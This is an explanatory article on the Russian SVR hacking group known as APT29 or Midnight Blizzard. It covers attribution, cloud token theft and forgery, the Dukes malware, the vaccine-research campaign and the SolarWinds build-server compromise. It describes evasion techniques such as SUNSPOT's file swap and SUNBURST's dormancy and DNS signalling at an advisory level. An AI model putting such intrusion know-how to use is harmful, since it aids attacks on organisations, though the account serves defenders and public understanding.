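# Russian foreign intelligence intrusions into software supply chains and cloud identity systems

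## How do organisations sign in to the cloud, and who are the intruders?

The SVR is Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. It descends from the First Chief Directorate, the foreign spying arm of the Soviet KGB, and now does part of its spying by breaking into computers. Its hackers have come to favour two indirect routes into governments and technology companies. The first is a supply-chain compromise, in which they break into a firm whose software or services the target trusts and use that trust to get into the target. In the best-known case, investigators found in December 2020 that someone had tampered with updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. The second route is through the systems that control who may sign in to a cloud service, meaning the email, storage and computing that organisations rent instead of running on their own machines. The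 hackers often combine the two routes. In the SolarWinds case, they got in through the tampered update and then moved on to their victims' cloud accounts.

### The SVR among the Russian services

Three Russian services have their own hackers, and news reports often confuse them. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, uses its hackers for sabotage as well as spying. Researchers at the security firm Mandiant found signs that it was coordinating with three pro-Russian activist hacking groups, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Mandiant finds evidence of Russia coordinating with hackers* (2022). The FSB, or Federal Security Service, is mainly a domestic security agency, but it also works against foreigners. Cold River, a group linked to the FSB, is best known for stealing login credentials, as Reuters' *Google identifies new malware linked to Russia-based hacking group* (2025) reports.

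The SVR's hackers are quieter. According to *Russia*, a UK government press release of April 2021, they had been breaking into European and NATO foreign and defence ministries since at least 2011, and targeting think tanks and research institutes since at least 2015. Google says the group focuses heavily on diplomatic and political intelligence and has breached technology firms to reach public-sector organisations. Microsoft (2026) also lists IT service providers and non-governmental organisations among its usual targets, and says the group's objectives "rarely change".

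### One group, many names

Microsoft calls the SVR's main hacking group Midnight Blizzard, and until 2023 called it Nobelium. The security company CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear. Other researchers call it the Dukes, after a family of malware. Mandiant's label, APT29 (for "advanced persistent threat"), became widely used, but Google, which owns Mandiant, replaced it with ICE RELIC in July 2026. MITRE's *APT29*, an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of hacking groups, lists other names, including Iron Ritual, NobleBaron and Dark Halo.

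The second word of each newer name identifies the country. "Blizzard" means Russia in Microsoft's list of names, and "RELIC" means Russia in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). Neither word shows which Russian service is involved.

| Service | Microsoft's name | Google's name since July 2026 | Older or other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVR | Midnight Blizzard | ICE RELIC | APT29, Cozy Bear |
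| GRU | Forest Blizzard | LAKE RELIC | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| GRU | Seashell Blizzard | SANDWORM RELIC | APT44, Sandworm |
| FSB | Star Blizzard | COLD RELIC | Cold River |
| FSB | Secret Blizzard | TURLA RELIC | Turla |

Companies use different names for the same intruders, surely in part for marketing, but also because each company sees only the intrusions that its own products and customers record. Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible for this reason. When Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a joint table of equivalent names, they said in Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that they were not trying to create a single standard. "APT29" and "Midnight Blizzard" refer to two bodies of evidence that overlap heavily. For most purposes one can treat them as the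 same group, but one company may have a record of a particular incident that the other lacks.

### Clusters and sub-clusters

Analysts usually group incidents into clusters before they know who is responsible. A cluster is a handful of incidents that share a server, a piece of malware or a way of working. Google labels each one with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised", and a number, while Microsoft uses the word Storm and four digits. Before giving a Storm cluster a full name or merging it into an existing group, Microsoft (2023) wants to know the intruders' infrastructure, tools, choice of victims and motive. Some clusters keep their numbers indefinitely.

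A sub-cluster is a set of activity that analysts track separately although they judge it to be part of a larger group. There is good reason to expect such divisions inside an intelligence service. Jenkins, Atkins and Black (2023), in *Backchannel Diplomacy*, saw APT29 use several infection methods at once in different operations, and inferred that separate teams were handling the break-ins. In 2026 Microsoft placed a cluster called Storm-2945 inside Midnight Blizzard because its phishing resembled that of an earlier sub-cluster, Storm-2372, and because it extracted email in a similar way, approached people through commercial messaging apps and picked similar victims. Some of its methods also looked like a GRU operation from the same spring, but Microsoft still assigned it to the SVR's group. Microsoft's public list can lag behind its judgements, and still describes Storm-2372 as a "group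 in development".

### The attribution of April 2021

On 15 April 2021 the United States and Britain publicly blamed the SVR for SolarWinds. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) listed APT29, Cozy Bear and the Dukes as other names for the SVR and stated that American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding. The same day, the United States sanctioned six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking and expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington, in a package that also responded to election interference and the occupation of Crimea. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible in *UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise* (2021).

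"Highly likely" and "high confidence" measure different things. "Highly likely" is a probability, roughly 80 to 90 per cent on the scale in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). "High confidence" is a rating of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, based on how much material there is, how good it is and how many assumptions the judgement depends on. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence because readers confuse them. It does not define the confidence levels, and agencies have drawn the lines between them in different places.

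That makes the change in the American assessment a little hard to interpret. In January 2021 the previous administration had called the intrusion "likely of Russian origin", and an official in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021) presented the April finding as an update of that one. On the American scale "likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent. The April statement attributed the intrusion to one agency instead of a whole country and gave its evidence a stronger rating, but it didn't give a probability.

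*Confidence assessment*, a guide by the security company Sophos, explains that a high-confidence attribution can still be wrong. Neither government set out its underlying intelligence in the April statements. Russian officials had disputed the first press reports in January, and the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. CrowdStrike and Estonia's foreign intelligence service had earlier published tentative links between Cozy Bear and the FSB. But governments can draw on sources that no security company has. Dutch intelligence, for example, reportedly got into the security cameras at the group's office in 2014 and watched who came and went.

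A year later, Mandiant reached the same conclusion as the governments. It had tracked the SolarWinds intruders as a separate cluster, UNC2452, but merged them into APT29 in spring 2022, according to an update to *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021). *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (Security Solutions Media, 2022) reports that Mandiant based the merger on first-hand data and a long comparison of the two sets of activity. This is useful corroboration, though Mandiant already knew the governments' conclusion.

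Confidence can also differ within a single finding. In 2026 Google had high confidence that three clusters of phishing activity were Russian but only moderate confidence that two of them belonged to ICE RELIC, as CyberInsider (2026) reported. Microsoft calls one of those two clusters Storm-2945.

### What happens when an employee opens her email

Suppose an official at a foreign ministry opens her work email. The ministry rents its email from Microsoft and has a tenant in Microsoft's cloud, a walled-off area with its own users, applications and settings. The tenant's administrators can create accounts, reset passwords and change what other users can do.

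The mail service does not check her password. It sends her browser to an identity provider, a separate system whose whole job is to establish who people are. Microsoft's is Entra ID (until 2023, Azure Active Directory). Then:

1. She types her password, and the identity provider checks it.
2. The identity provider asks for a second proof, perhaps a prompt on her phone or a hardware key. This is multifactor authentication, or MFA.
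3. The identity provider writes a token, a short piece of data with her identity, her tenant, the service she wants and an expiry time, and signs it.
4. Her browser hands the token to the mail service, which checks the signature and the expiry time and opens her mailbox.

The whole arrangement depends on the signature in step 3. The identity provider signs the token with a secret key, which is the only key that can produce a valid signature. Any service that needs to check the signature can do so with a matching public key. The signature depends on the exact contents of the token, so changing even one character, such as a letter in the user's name, makes the check fail. The mail service can therefore accept the token without seeing the user's password or phone.

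To spare people from signing in again every few minutes, the identity provider usually issues two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox, and in Entra ID it typically lasts between 60 and 90 minutes. The refresh token is used only to obtain new access tokens in the background. It typically lasts 90 days and is replaced with each use, so a person who works regularly may go months without typing a password. An administrator can revoke a refresh token, but an access token that has already been issued will usually work until it expires. Browsers keep a similar record, called a session cookie, which lets a website recognise a visitor who has already signed in.

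Many organisations had their own staff directories and sign-in servers before they moved to the cloud, and they kept them and connected them to the cloud through federation. The ministry sets its tenant to accept sign-ins that the ministry's own server has verified. The official proves who she is to that server, which signs a token, commonly in a format called SAML, and the cloud accepts it. The token can also state that she has passed MFA, in which case the cloud need not ask for it again. This arrangement adds a second signing key, and the ministry itself has to protect the machine that holds it.

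### Programs that sign in

Programs can have accounts too. The official may want a scheduling tool to read her calendar, but giving it her password would be unwise. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, lets her grant the tool limited permission instead. She approves a request on a sign-in page, and the tool receives its own tokens. A program with this kind of permission is called an OAuth application.

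Some applications act for one person and can access only what that person can, while others act in their own right. A backup program, for instance, may have permission to read every mailbox in the ministry, and an administrator has to approve permission that broad. Each application has a service principal in the tenant, an account that represents the program there and carries its permissions. The program signs in to that account with its own credential, either a long secret string or a certificate. No person is present to answer an MFA prompt, so the program signs in without one. A service principal can have more than one credential, so somebody with sufficient rights can add another while the original program keeps working.

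### Stealing a token, forging one, being granted one

The mail service checks that a token is genuine and in date, but it doesn't ordinarily check how the bearer got it. Some services make stolen tokens harder to use by tying them to a particular device or checking again when the location changes. Anyone who holds a valid token needs no password and meets no MFA prompt, because both checks took place before the token was issued. A signing key lets its holder make new tokens without passing either check. Stronger passwords therefore don't prevent the use of stolen or forged tokens.

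An intruder who steals a token copies one that the identity provider issued to a real user. In the SolarWinds operation, the intruders copied cookies from the browsers of chosen employees and used them to reach cloud services, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). Malware that Microsoft analysed in 2026 collected access and refresh tokens from infected Windows computers. The thief has the victim's permissions until the token expires or an administrator revokes it.

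Forging a token requires a signing key that the tenant trusts. The SolarWinds intruders took keys from some victims' federation servers and signed tokens in the names of users they chose, which also got them past MFA. MITRE records that in other cases they used administrator rights to change a tenant's federation settings so that it would trust their own certificate. Resetting the impersonated user's password does not stop either method, so the defender has to replace the stolen key or remove the intruders' certificate.

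Intruders can also get the identity provider to issue them a genuine token by having an authorised user's account approve it. In device code phishing, the intruder starts a sign-in and tricks the victim into completing it, including MFA, on a genuine Microsoft page, which gives the intruder a signed-in session. Intruders who have already taken over an administrator account can approve access themselves. According to MITRE, the intruders in the SolarWinds operation added credentials to existing applications and service principals, gave some of them permission to read mail, and granted a new service principal administrator privileges over the whole company. This kind of access can outlast any single token because the application can request another.

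These categories can overlap, because an intruder can steal the token produced by a sign-in that the victim approved. SecurityBrief UK reported that a Russian cluster, which Google tracks separately from the SVR's group, sent people through a real Google login and then collected the resulting token from the browser's address bar.

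## How did Russian foreign intelligence hacking move from malware to cloud accounts?

For roughly its first ten years of known activity, Midnight Blizzard mostly installed malware on its victims' own computers. The fullest account of that period is *The Dukes*, which the Finnish security company F-Secure published in September 2015. The report sorts F-Secure's samples of the group's malware, which date back to November 2008, into nine families, each with a name ending in "Duke".

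An intrusion usually began with a spear-phishing email, written for a particular person or office. It carried a Word or PDF file, or a link, that installed the malware while the recipient looked at a harmless document. The malware then gathered files and passwords, sent them to a server the group controlled, and received further instructions from that server.

### The Dukes, 2008 to 2015

Some of the families were plain information stealers. Others were backdoors, programs that let an intruder come back and run commands.

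| Family | First known | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PinchDuke | November 2008 | Stole saved passwords and selected files |
| GeminiDuke | January 2009 | Recorded how the computer was set up |
| CosmicDuke | January 2010 | Logged keystrokes, took screenshots, stole files and passwords |
| MiniDuke | May 2011 | Small backdoor for running commands |
| CozyDuke | 2011 | Platform to which operators added modules as they needed them |
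| OnionDuke | February 2013 | Modular; stole passwords and could flood websites with traffic |
| SeaDuke | October 2014 | Backdoor for Windows and Linux, kept for selected victims |
| HammerDuke | February 2015 | Windows backdoor, also kept for selected victims |
| CloudDuke | July 2015 | Backdoors, one of them run through Microsoft's OneDrive storage service |

The targets are unusually well documented because PinchDuke's developers put a label in each copy, often with the date and the intended victim. Two labels from November 2008 refer to Turkish websites with news about Chechnya. Labels from 2009 point to Georgia's defence ministry, the foreign ministries of Turkey and Uganda, and an American foreign policy think tank. In April 2009 the group sent infected documents to that think tank and to government bodies in Poland and the Czech Republic. Eleven days earlier, President Obama had said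 he would go ahead with a missile defence system based in those two countries, and F-Secure's researchers believed the group wanted to learn the two governments' views on it.

The group's Ukraine-related campaigns are better evidence of its purpose. Many of its decoy documents in 2013 concerned Ukrainian foreign policy, but these campaigns declined after protests began in Kyiv that November, just as other suspected Russian groups were increasing theirs. F-Secure attributed the decline to Russia's move from diplomacy to direct action, because it believed the group collected intelligence for diplomats. The use of CosmicDuke against Russian-speaking dealers in illegal drugs in September 2013 doesn't fit this explanation, and the researchers thought it was a temporary assignment.

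By 2015 the group had settled into a two-stage method. That January it sent thousands of people emails that looked like ordinary spam about incoming faxes, with links to the CozyDuke malware. CozyDuke quickly collected whatever data it could find. The operators looked through the results, chose the victims worth pursuing, and installed a second backdoor, SeaDuke or HammerDuke, on their computers. A security team that removed CozyDuke could easily think it had dealt with the problem, since the second backdoor left different traces.

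Publicity did little to stop the group. After F-Secure and Kaspersky described CosmicDuke in July 2014, its developers took about four weeks to strip out old code and falsely date one component to March 2010, though it contained software that did not exist until July 2013. Two security companies published analyses of CloudDuke on 14 and 16 July 2015, and on 20 July the group began sending a new wave of emails with the same malware. F-Secure took this as a sign that the group was confident nobody would punish it.

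Some of the group's later methods had precedents in these years. Its earliest known malware, PinchDuke, was collecting saved passwords for services such as Yahoo and Google Talk in 2008. CloudDuke passed its commands through OneDrive, where defenders had trouble telling them from an employee's normal use, but it used the cloud service only to hide its activity, and the information it sought was still on the victim's computer. The group also tampered with software. In 2013 it put OnionDuke inside copies of legitimate programs on file-sharing sites, and for about seven months in 2014 it added the malware to programs that people downloaded through a relay in the Tor anonymity network. These attacks were very different from the later ones on suppliers. One resulting network had about 1,400 computers, with the largest shares in Mongolia and India, and F-Secure could not determine exactly what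 it was for.

### Washington, as seen from Moscow and The Hague

In 2014 the group got into unclassified systems at the US State Department and then the White House. Its malware had turned up that March at a private research institute in Washington, where the intruders used real accounts to send the monkey video to people in government. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2015) noted reports that CozyDuke was behind both government break-ins.

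In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, had broken into the group's computers in the summer of 2014 and had also gained access to its office cameras. The AIVD reportedly used this access to watch the intrusions at the State Department and then the White House, and it warned America's National Security Agency (NSA). The account comes from unnamed officials.

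The same access reportedly provided the first warning that Cozy Bear had entered the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party, in the summer of 2015. The NSA passed on what the Dutch had seen, and an FBI office alerted the DNC's technical staff that August, but the DNC's leaders did not learn of the intrusion until April 2016. CrowdStrike, which the DNC hired to investigate, found both Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear, the GRU's group, which had arrived that April. It found no sign that either group knew of the other, and they had separately stolen the same credentials.

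American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with stealing and leaking Democratic emails. Cozy Bear seems not to have leaked what it read, as one would expect from a foreign intelligence service. It used two tools at the DNC. One was SeaDuke (CrowdStrike called it SeaDaddy), which was still in use some eight months after F-Secure had published a description of it. The other was a disguised script for PowerShell, a tool that comes with Windows. CrowdStrike's Dmitri Alperovitch noted that the intruders relied heavily on such built-in tools. This practice, called "living off the land", leaves less foreign code for security software to find.

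In January 2017 the group sent phishing emails to at least nine people in Norway, including some in the defence and foreign ministries and the Labour Party. Researchers then reported few new sightings of the group, and it was unclear whether it had disbanded or rebuilt itself.

In October 2019 the Slovak security company ESET described an operation by the group that it traced back to 2013 and named Operation Ghost. The victims were three European foreign ministries and the Washington embassy of an EU country. HC3 (2024), the US health department's cybersecurity centre, includes the same victims in its history of the group. ESET found three new malware families, PolyglotDuke, RegDuke and FatDuke. The operation had been running throughout the noisy campaigns of 2014 and 2015, the DNC investigation and the publication of F-Secure's study, and none of them had exposed it. The group evidently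 kept some of its tools well apart from the rest. Public reports can therefore miss periods of activity, and a change in what researchers find may not reflect a change in everything the group does.

### The campaign against COVID-19 vaccine research

On 16 July 2020 British, Canadian and American agencies announced that APT29 had been targeting vaccine developers in all three countries throughout the year. In the *Advisory* (2020) published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the NCSC and Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, judged the group "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services", and the NSA agreed. CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, endorsed only the technical details and the protective advice, but CSE's own announcement (2020) listed it among the supporters of the attribution. None of the agencies named the SVR. The following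 April, when the American and British governments blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds compromise, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a list of flaws that SVR hackers were exploiting. It included all four flaws that the agencies had named in the vaccine campaign and referred readers to the 2020 advisory.

The agencies did not identify the victims either. The Independent reported that Oxford University and Imperial College London, which were both developing vaccines, were believed to be among the targets.

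The intruders began with equipment that organisations have to leave reachable from the internet, such as the gateway staff use to connect from home. They scanned the addresses of particular research organisations for known weaknesses, then used attack code that others had already published. The NCSC's examples of products exploited this way were remote-access equipment from Citrix, Pulse Secure and Fortinet, and the Zimbra email system. All four flaws have numbers from 2018 or 2019 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Organisations that had promptly installed the manufacturers' fixes would have been safe from this part of the campaign.

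The group also broke into vulnerable systems much more widely, including many that had little or no intelligence value at the time. The agencies thought it was after credentials, and that it might be storing them in case an organisation became interesting later. It also used spear-phishing to get passwords for login pages. Once inside a network, it would install more tools, look for genuine credentials it could use to return, or both. An intruder with a working password no longer needs the original flaw, so patching it after the break-in would not have been enough.

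The group installed its own malware on some networks. WellMess could run commands and move files in and out of the victim's system. Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT, had documented it in July 2018, and it had been active on and off since, according to Kaspersky's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020). But nobody had publicly connected it to APT29. WellMail was a smaller tool that ran commands on Linux machines and sent back the results. The NCSC analysts named it for the word "mail" in its file paths and its use of a network port normally reserved for email. They also described SoreFang, which fetched further malware and probably targeted devices made by the Chinese company Sangfor. Other groups were attacking Sangfor devices too, so the agencies cautioned against blaming APT29 for every such case.

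WellMess and WellMail contained fixed digital certificates that protected the connection to their servers, and these certificates had distinctive details that defenders could search for. The agencies published the details with a long list of server addresses and file fingerprints. Anyone could use the list to check a network for the malware, but it did not show who was behind it. The public had to take largely on trust the claim that those people worked for Russian intelligence.

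### What were they after, and did they get it?

The agencies thought it "highly likely" that the aim was to steal information and intellectual property about developing and testing vaccines. In a statement reposted by Wired-Gov as *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020), the British Foreign Office put the probability that APT29 was part of Russian intelligence at 95 per cent or more, and the probability that the group was collecting vaccine or virus research at 80 to 90 per cent.

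Nobody has publicly established that the group obtained any vaccine data. Fox and Kelion reported in the BBC's *Coronavirus* that the NCSC would not say whether the hackers had stolen anything. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*, officials hinted that the attacks had not been hugely successful. DW's *Russian hackers accused of targeting vaccine research* reported that the NCSC did not believe the hackers had compromised individuals' confidential information. That does not rule out the theft of laboratory results or manufacturing methods.

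The agencies also disagreed somewhat about the harm. CSE said the activity hindered the response to the pandemic, while the NCSC told reporters that it had not hindered vaccine research. The NSA believed the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine and had no interest in sabotaging anyone else's. Institutes do lose time investigating break-ins, which gives CSE's claim some support, but nobody produced an example of a delayed trial.

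Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, denied the accusation, saying that Russia had "nothing at all to do with these attempts". The Foreign Ministry called it too vague and contradictory to understand, as The Week's *How Russian hackers went after the world’s coronavirus vaccine secrets* reported. Andrey Kelin, the ambassador in London, told the BBC that it was impossible to link hackers to any one country, according to KFF Health News' *Russia Tries To Distance Itself From Cyberattack Allegations*. His claim is too strong, given what the Dutch had reportedly seen in 2014. The ministry's complaint about vagueness has more merit, since the agencies had not named a victim or described a theft.

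Several other intelligence services were interested in the same research, so not every intrusion should be attributed to the SVR. In May 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had warned that China-linked hackers were trying to break into American organisations studying COVID-19, according to Silicon UK's *Coronavirus*. In November Microsoft reported attempted intrusions against seven companies working on vaccines and treatments, and attributed them to the GRU group now called Forest Blizzard and to two North Korean groups. A month later the European Medicines Agency disclosed, without naming a culprit, that intruders had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online.

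### Why go after the cloud?

The group had already begun to change its methods by the time of the vaccine campaign. From 2018 onwards, the FBI saw the SVR shift from malware on victims' networks to cloud resources, especially email, according to the FBI and DHS's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* (2021). Nextgov's *Federal Agencies Detail Russian Tactics Used in Recent Cyber Intrusions* (2021) quotes the passage. In 2022, CrowdStrike described intrusions in which the group had been using stolen browser cookies since mid-2019 to open Office 365 accounts without meeting an MFA prompt, as HC3 summarises. Both dates are earlier than the discovery of the SolarWinds operation.

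The simplest reason for the change is that email moved to the cloud. A foreign ministry that kept its correspondence on its own server in 2009 may have been renting mailboxes from Microsoft by 2019. For a service that mainly wants to read diplomatic correspondence, breaking into the ministry's network became an indirect way to get it. The move also closed some of the old ways in, because the cloud company now maintains the mail servers and fixes their flaws. ACA Global, a compliance consultancy, draws on the 2024 allied advisory to make the point that moving to the cloud cuts intruders off from on-premises weaknesses they used to exploit.

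Malware had meanwhile become harder to hide. Older antivirus programs mostly compared files with a list of known malware, which the Dukes' developers could evade by changing a few parts of their code. Endpoint detection software, which large organisations adopted widely during the 2010s, records what programs do on each computer and raises an alarm over suspicious behaviour. It may therefore detect a new backdoor that no analyst has seen before. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Russia's Cyber Strategy* (2021) argues more broadly that staying hidden takes restraint and growing technical skill as detection and monitoring tools multiply. An intruder with a valid password or token can sign in to a cloud mailbox from their own computer, where the victim's endpoint software isn't running. The FBI and DHS thought that this probably made detection less likely. Neither agency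 measured the difference, however, and the SVR has never explained its choices, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the SVR moved to cloud accounts to avoid detection.

### The allied advisory of 2024

Britain's NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, described the newer methods on 26 February 2024 in an advisory called *SVR Cyber Actors Adapt Tactics for Initial Cloud Access*. The NSA's *Russian Cyber Actors Target Cloud-Hosted Infrastructure* (2024) presents them as a response to the growing number of targets that keep their information in the cloud. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of CSE, lists what the group was doing:

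- It tried common passwords against many accounts, a method known as password spraying, and guessed repeatedly at the passwords of single accounts.
- It went after system accounts, which belong to programs and services and have no employee behind them to notice something odd.
- It used cloud tokens in place of passwords.
- It tried to register its own devices with a victim's cloud, in some cases by sending an employee one MFA prompt after another in the hope that the employee would eventually approve one.
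- It sent its traffic through home internet connections, so that a sign-in seemed to come from an ordinary household and not from a rented server.

None of these steps requires rare skills or a program on the victim's computer, and password guessing is an old technique. The agencies therefore insisted, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Alert on APT29’s Cloud Infiltration Tactics*, that basic security measures could help even against an organisation capable of the SolarWinds operation. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NCSC, global partners expose SVR cyber espionage tactics targeting cloud environments* reports that the agencies had also seen the group expand its usual targets to include aviation, education, law enforcement, local and state councils, government finance departments and military organisations.

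### The malware that never went away

It would be neat if the group had put down one set of tools in 2018 and picked up another, but the evidence doesn't support that. WellMess itself first came to researchers' attention in 2018, the year from which the FBI dates the shift. The group was still using it a year after the vaccine advisory had exposed it, as SecurityWeek's *Russia’s APT29 Still Actively Delivering Malware Used in COVID-19 Vaccine Spying* reported. The intruders who used stolen cookies from 2019 also carried two custom malware families, GoldMax and TrailBlazer. And in October 2024 FBI, NSA, CNMF and NCSC (2024) listed custom malware alongside cloud exploitation and living off the land among the SVR's current methods. (CNMF is a unit of the US military's Cyber Command.)

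Part of the apparent change may reflect differences in what each company could see. F-Secure sold antivirus software and saw what its products caught on customers' computers, so its history of the group is a history of malware. Much of the later evidence comes from Microsoft and other companies that can see cloud sign-ins. F-Secure would have had little chance of knowing if the group was logging in to webmail with the passwords that PinchDuke collected in 2008. But the FBI could see both kinds of intrusion and reported a real change of emphasis. There was also far less official email in the cloud to steal in 2008.

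Recent evidence suggests that the group may still use malware. ThreatRoundup's *APT29 Stopped Breaking In and Started Asking for Your Login* (2026) summarises a December 2026 profile in which the security company CYFIRMA finds a move from supply-chain attacks and exploited servers to the abuse of sign-ins. The profile also includes a May 2026 campaign in which hijacked hotel Wi-Fi pages offered travellers fake updates containing a remote-control program and an information stealer. CYFIRMA rates the link between these recent cases and APT29 as only possible to likely, while Microsoft counts the cluster responsible, Storm-2945, as part of Midnight Blizzard. If Microsoft is right, the group was still putting custom malware on people's computers eight years after the FBI first noticed it turning to the cloud. Malware can also help the group get into cloud accounts, because an infected laptop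 is a good place to find the tokens that open them.

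## How was SolarWinds' software turned into a way into its customers?

Orion, the SolarWinds product in which the SVR's hackers hid their backdoor, lets IT staff monitor the servers, routers and programs on their network from one screen. It runs on a server inside that network and often holds passwords for the equipment it monitors. Its users included many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They routinely installed its updates. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* describes how an administrator logged in to a SolarWinds website and the update then arrived on the organisation's servers. Anyone who controlled the contents of an update could therefore put a program inside thousands of networks, on servers that normally connected to the other equipment there.

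### First access and a trial run

SolarWinds at first traced the intrusion to September 2019, the month of the earliest suspicious activity reported in its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* gives the day as 4 September. Many accounts still use this date, but by May 2021 the company's investigators had evidence that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They therefore arrived in about January 2019, or earlier. They had obtained credentials and used the time to study the company's internal systems, including its Office 365 accounts and the machines it used to develop software.

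How the intruders first got in is still uncertain. SolarWinds narrowed the possibilities to a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. It ruled out a known flaw it had failed to patch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later alleged that the earliest confirmed access came through a weakness in SolarWinds' VPN, the connection staff use to reach the company network from outside. No court tested this allegation, and TechTarget reports that the SEC conceded the intruders might have got in earlier by other means.

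In October 2019 the intruders inserted test code, without a backdoor, into a version of Orion to find out whether they could alter the software. SolarWinds sent this version to its customers, and nobody noticed the change. The tests continued into November. By then the intruders knew that an alteration could pass through the company's whole production process and reach customers. They had risked little, since anyone who found the test code would not have found a working backdoor.

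### SUNSPOT, the implant on the build server

Software companies keep their source code, the text that programmers write, in a repository that records every change and who made it. To produce an update, a build server takes a copy of the source code and compiles it, or translates it into a program that a computer can run. The company then signs the program and publishes it. The SolarWinds intruders used malware that investigators named SUNSPOT to tamper with this process just before compilation.

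A timestamp inside SUNSPOT suggests that its developers built it on 20 February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the companies that investigated the break-in for SolarWinds, describes how it worked. In outline:

1. SUNSPOT watched the programs running on the build server until it saw a build begin, and then checked whether the product was Orion.
2. It checked that one particular source file was the version its developers expected, and that its own altered version of that file was intact.
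3. If both checks passed, it set the original file aside and put the altered one in its place before the compiler read it.
4. It waited for the build to finish and then restored the original.

The second step made it less likely that the swap would break the build. If SolarWinds' programmers had recently changed the file, the altered version might no longer have worked with the rest of Orion, and developers investigating the failed build might have found SUNSPOT. To avoid discovery, the intruders also made sure that their code would not cause compiler warnings, and they gave themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting it halfway through a swap. CrowdStrike inferred that they had understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool, which fits with the months they had spent inside the company.

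The intruders never altered the source code repository, so code review could not have caught the change. SUNSPOT kept the altered code on the build server only while the build ran and then restored the original, so checking the source files there the next morning would not have revealed it either. The only lasting evidence in the product was in the compiled program, which a reviewer can't easily read. One way to find such a change is to build the same source code again on a separate system and compare the results, which SolarWinds later began doing.

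The digital signature failed for a different reason. SolarWinds signed its finished files with a secret key, much as an identity provider signs a token, so that customers could check that a file came from SolarWinds and hadn't been changed since it was signed. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that SolarWinds signed one of the files containing the backdoor on 24 March 2020. The signature was genuine because the intruders had made their change before SolarWinds signed the file. They didn't need to steal the key, and the check would have passed for a customer who verified the signature before installing the update.

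SolarWinds did not find the backdoor in any of its more than 70 products outside the Orion family. The intruders had apparently chosen one product and adapted their tool to it.

### SUNBURST, the backdoor in the update

The backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted, called SUNBURST, shipped in versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. Customers who installed one of these versions got a working copy of Orion with a small extra program inside a component that Orion normally loaded.

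SUNBURST did nothing for its first 12 to 14 days. An administrator watching the server closely after the update would have seen nothing unusual, and a security company that ran the update on a test machine for a day or two would probably have missed it too. SUNBURST then checked where it was running. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) found in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that it stopped if the computer did not belong to an organisation's managed network. It also stopped if the network's name was on a list of names that probably belonged to SolarWinds, whose developers might have noticed something odd. If it found certain tools that analysts use to study malware, it paused and tried again later. It also tried to disable some security products.

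Once the checks were complete, SUNBURST contacted the intruders through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to translate names into numerical addresses. It looked up a long, random-looking name under a domain that the intruders owned. The name contained an identifier for the infected computer and, in coded form, the name of the victim's internal network. Because the intruders ran the DNS server for that domain, they received every lookup and could tell which organisation had just installed their backdoor.

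The intruders' answer looked like an ordinary numerical address, but SUNBURST processed it as a command. Depending on the address, SUNBURST kept waiting and asked again, became active, or shut down permanently. This let the intruders choose which of thousands of organisations to spy on. Most copies stayed in the waiting stage.

An active copy received the address of another server, from which the intruders could send it detailed commands. It could then collect information about the computer it was on, copy files in and out, start and stop programs, and restart the machine. SUNBURST made this traffic look like that of the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine feature that sends usage data to SolarWinds. FireEye found that the intruders often set up separate servers for each victim, so that an organisation that discovered one could not use its address to find the other victims.

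The selectiveness was probably as important to the operation's secrecy as any of the disguises, because each active copy produced more traffic and gave a security team another chance to notice it. An intelligence service also has only so many people to read stolen email, and would have had little use for access to most of Orion's customers.

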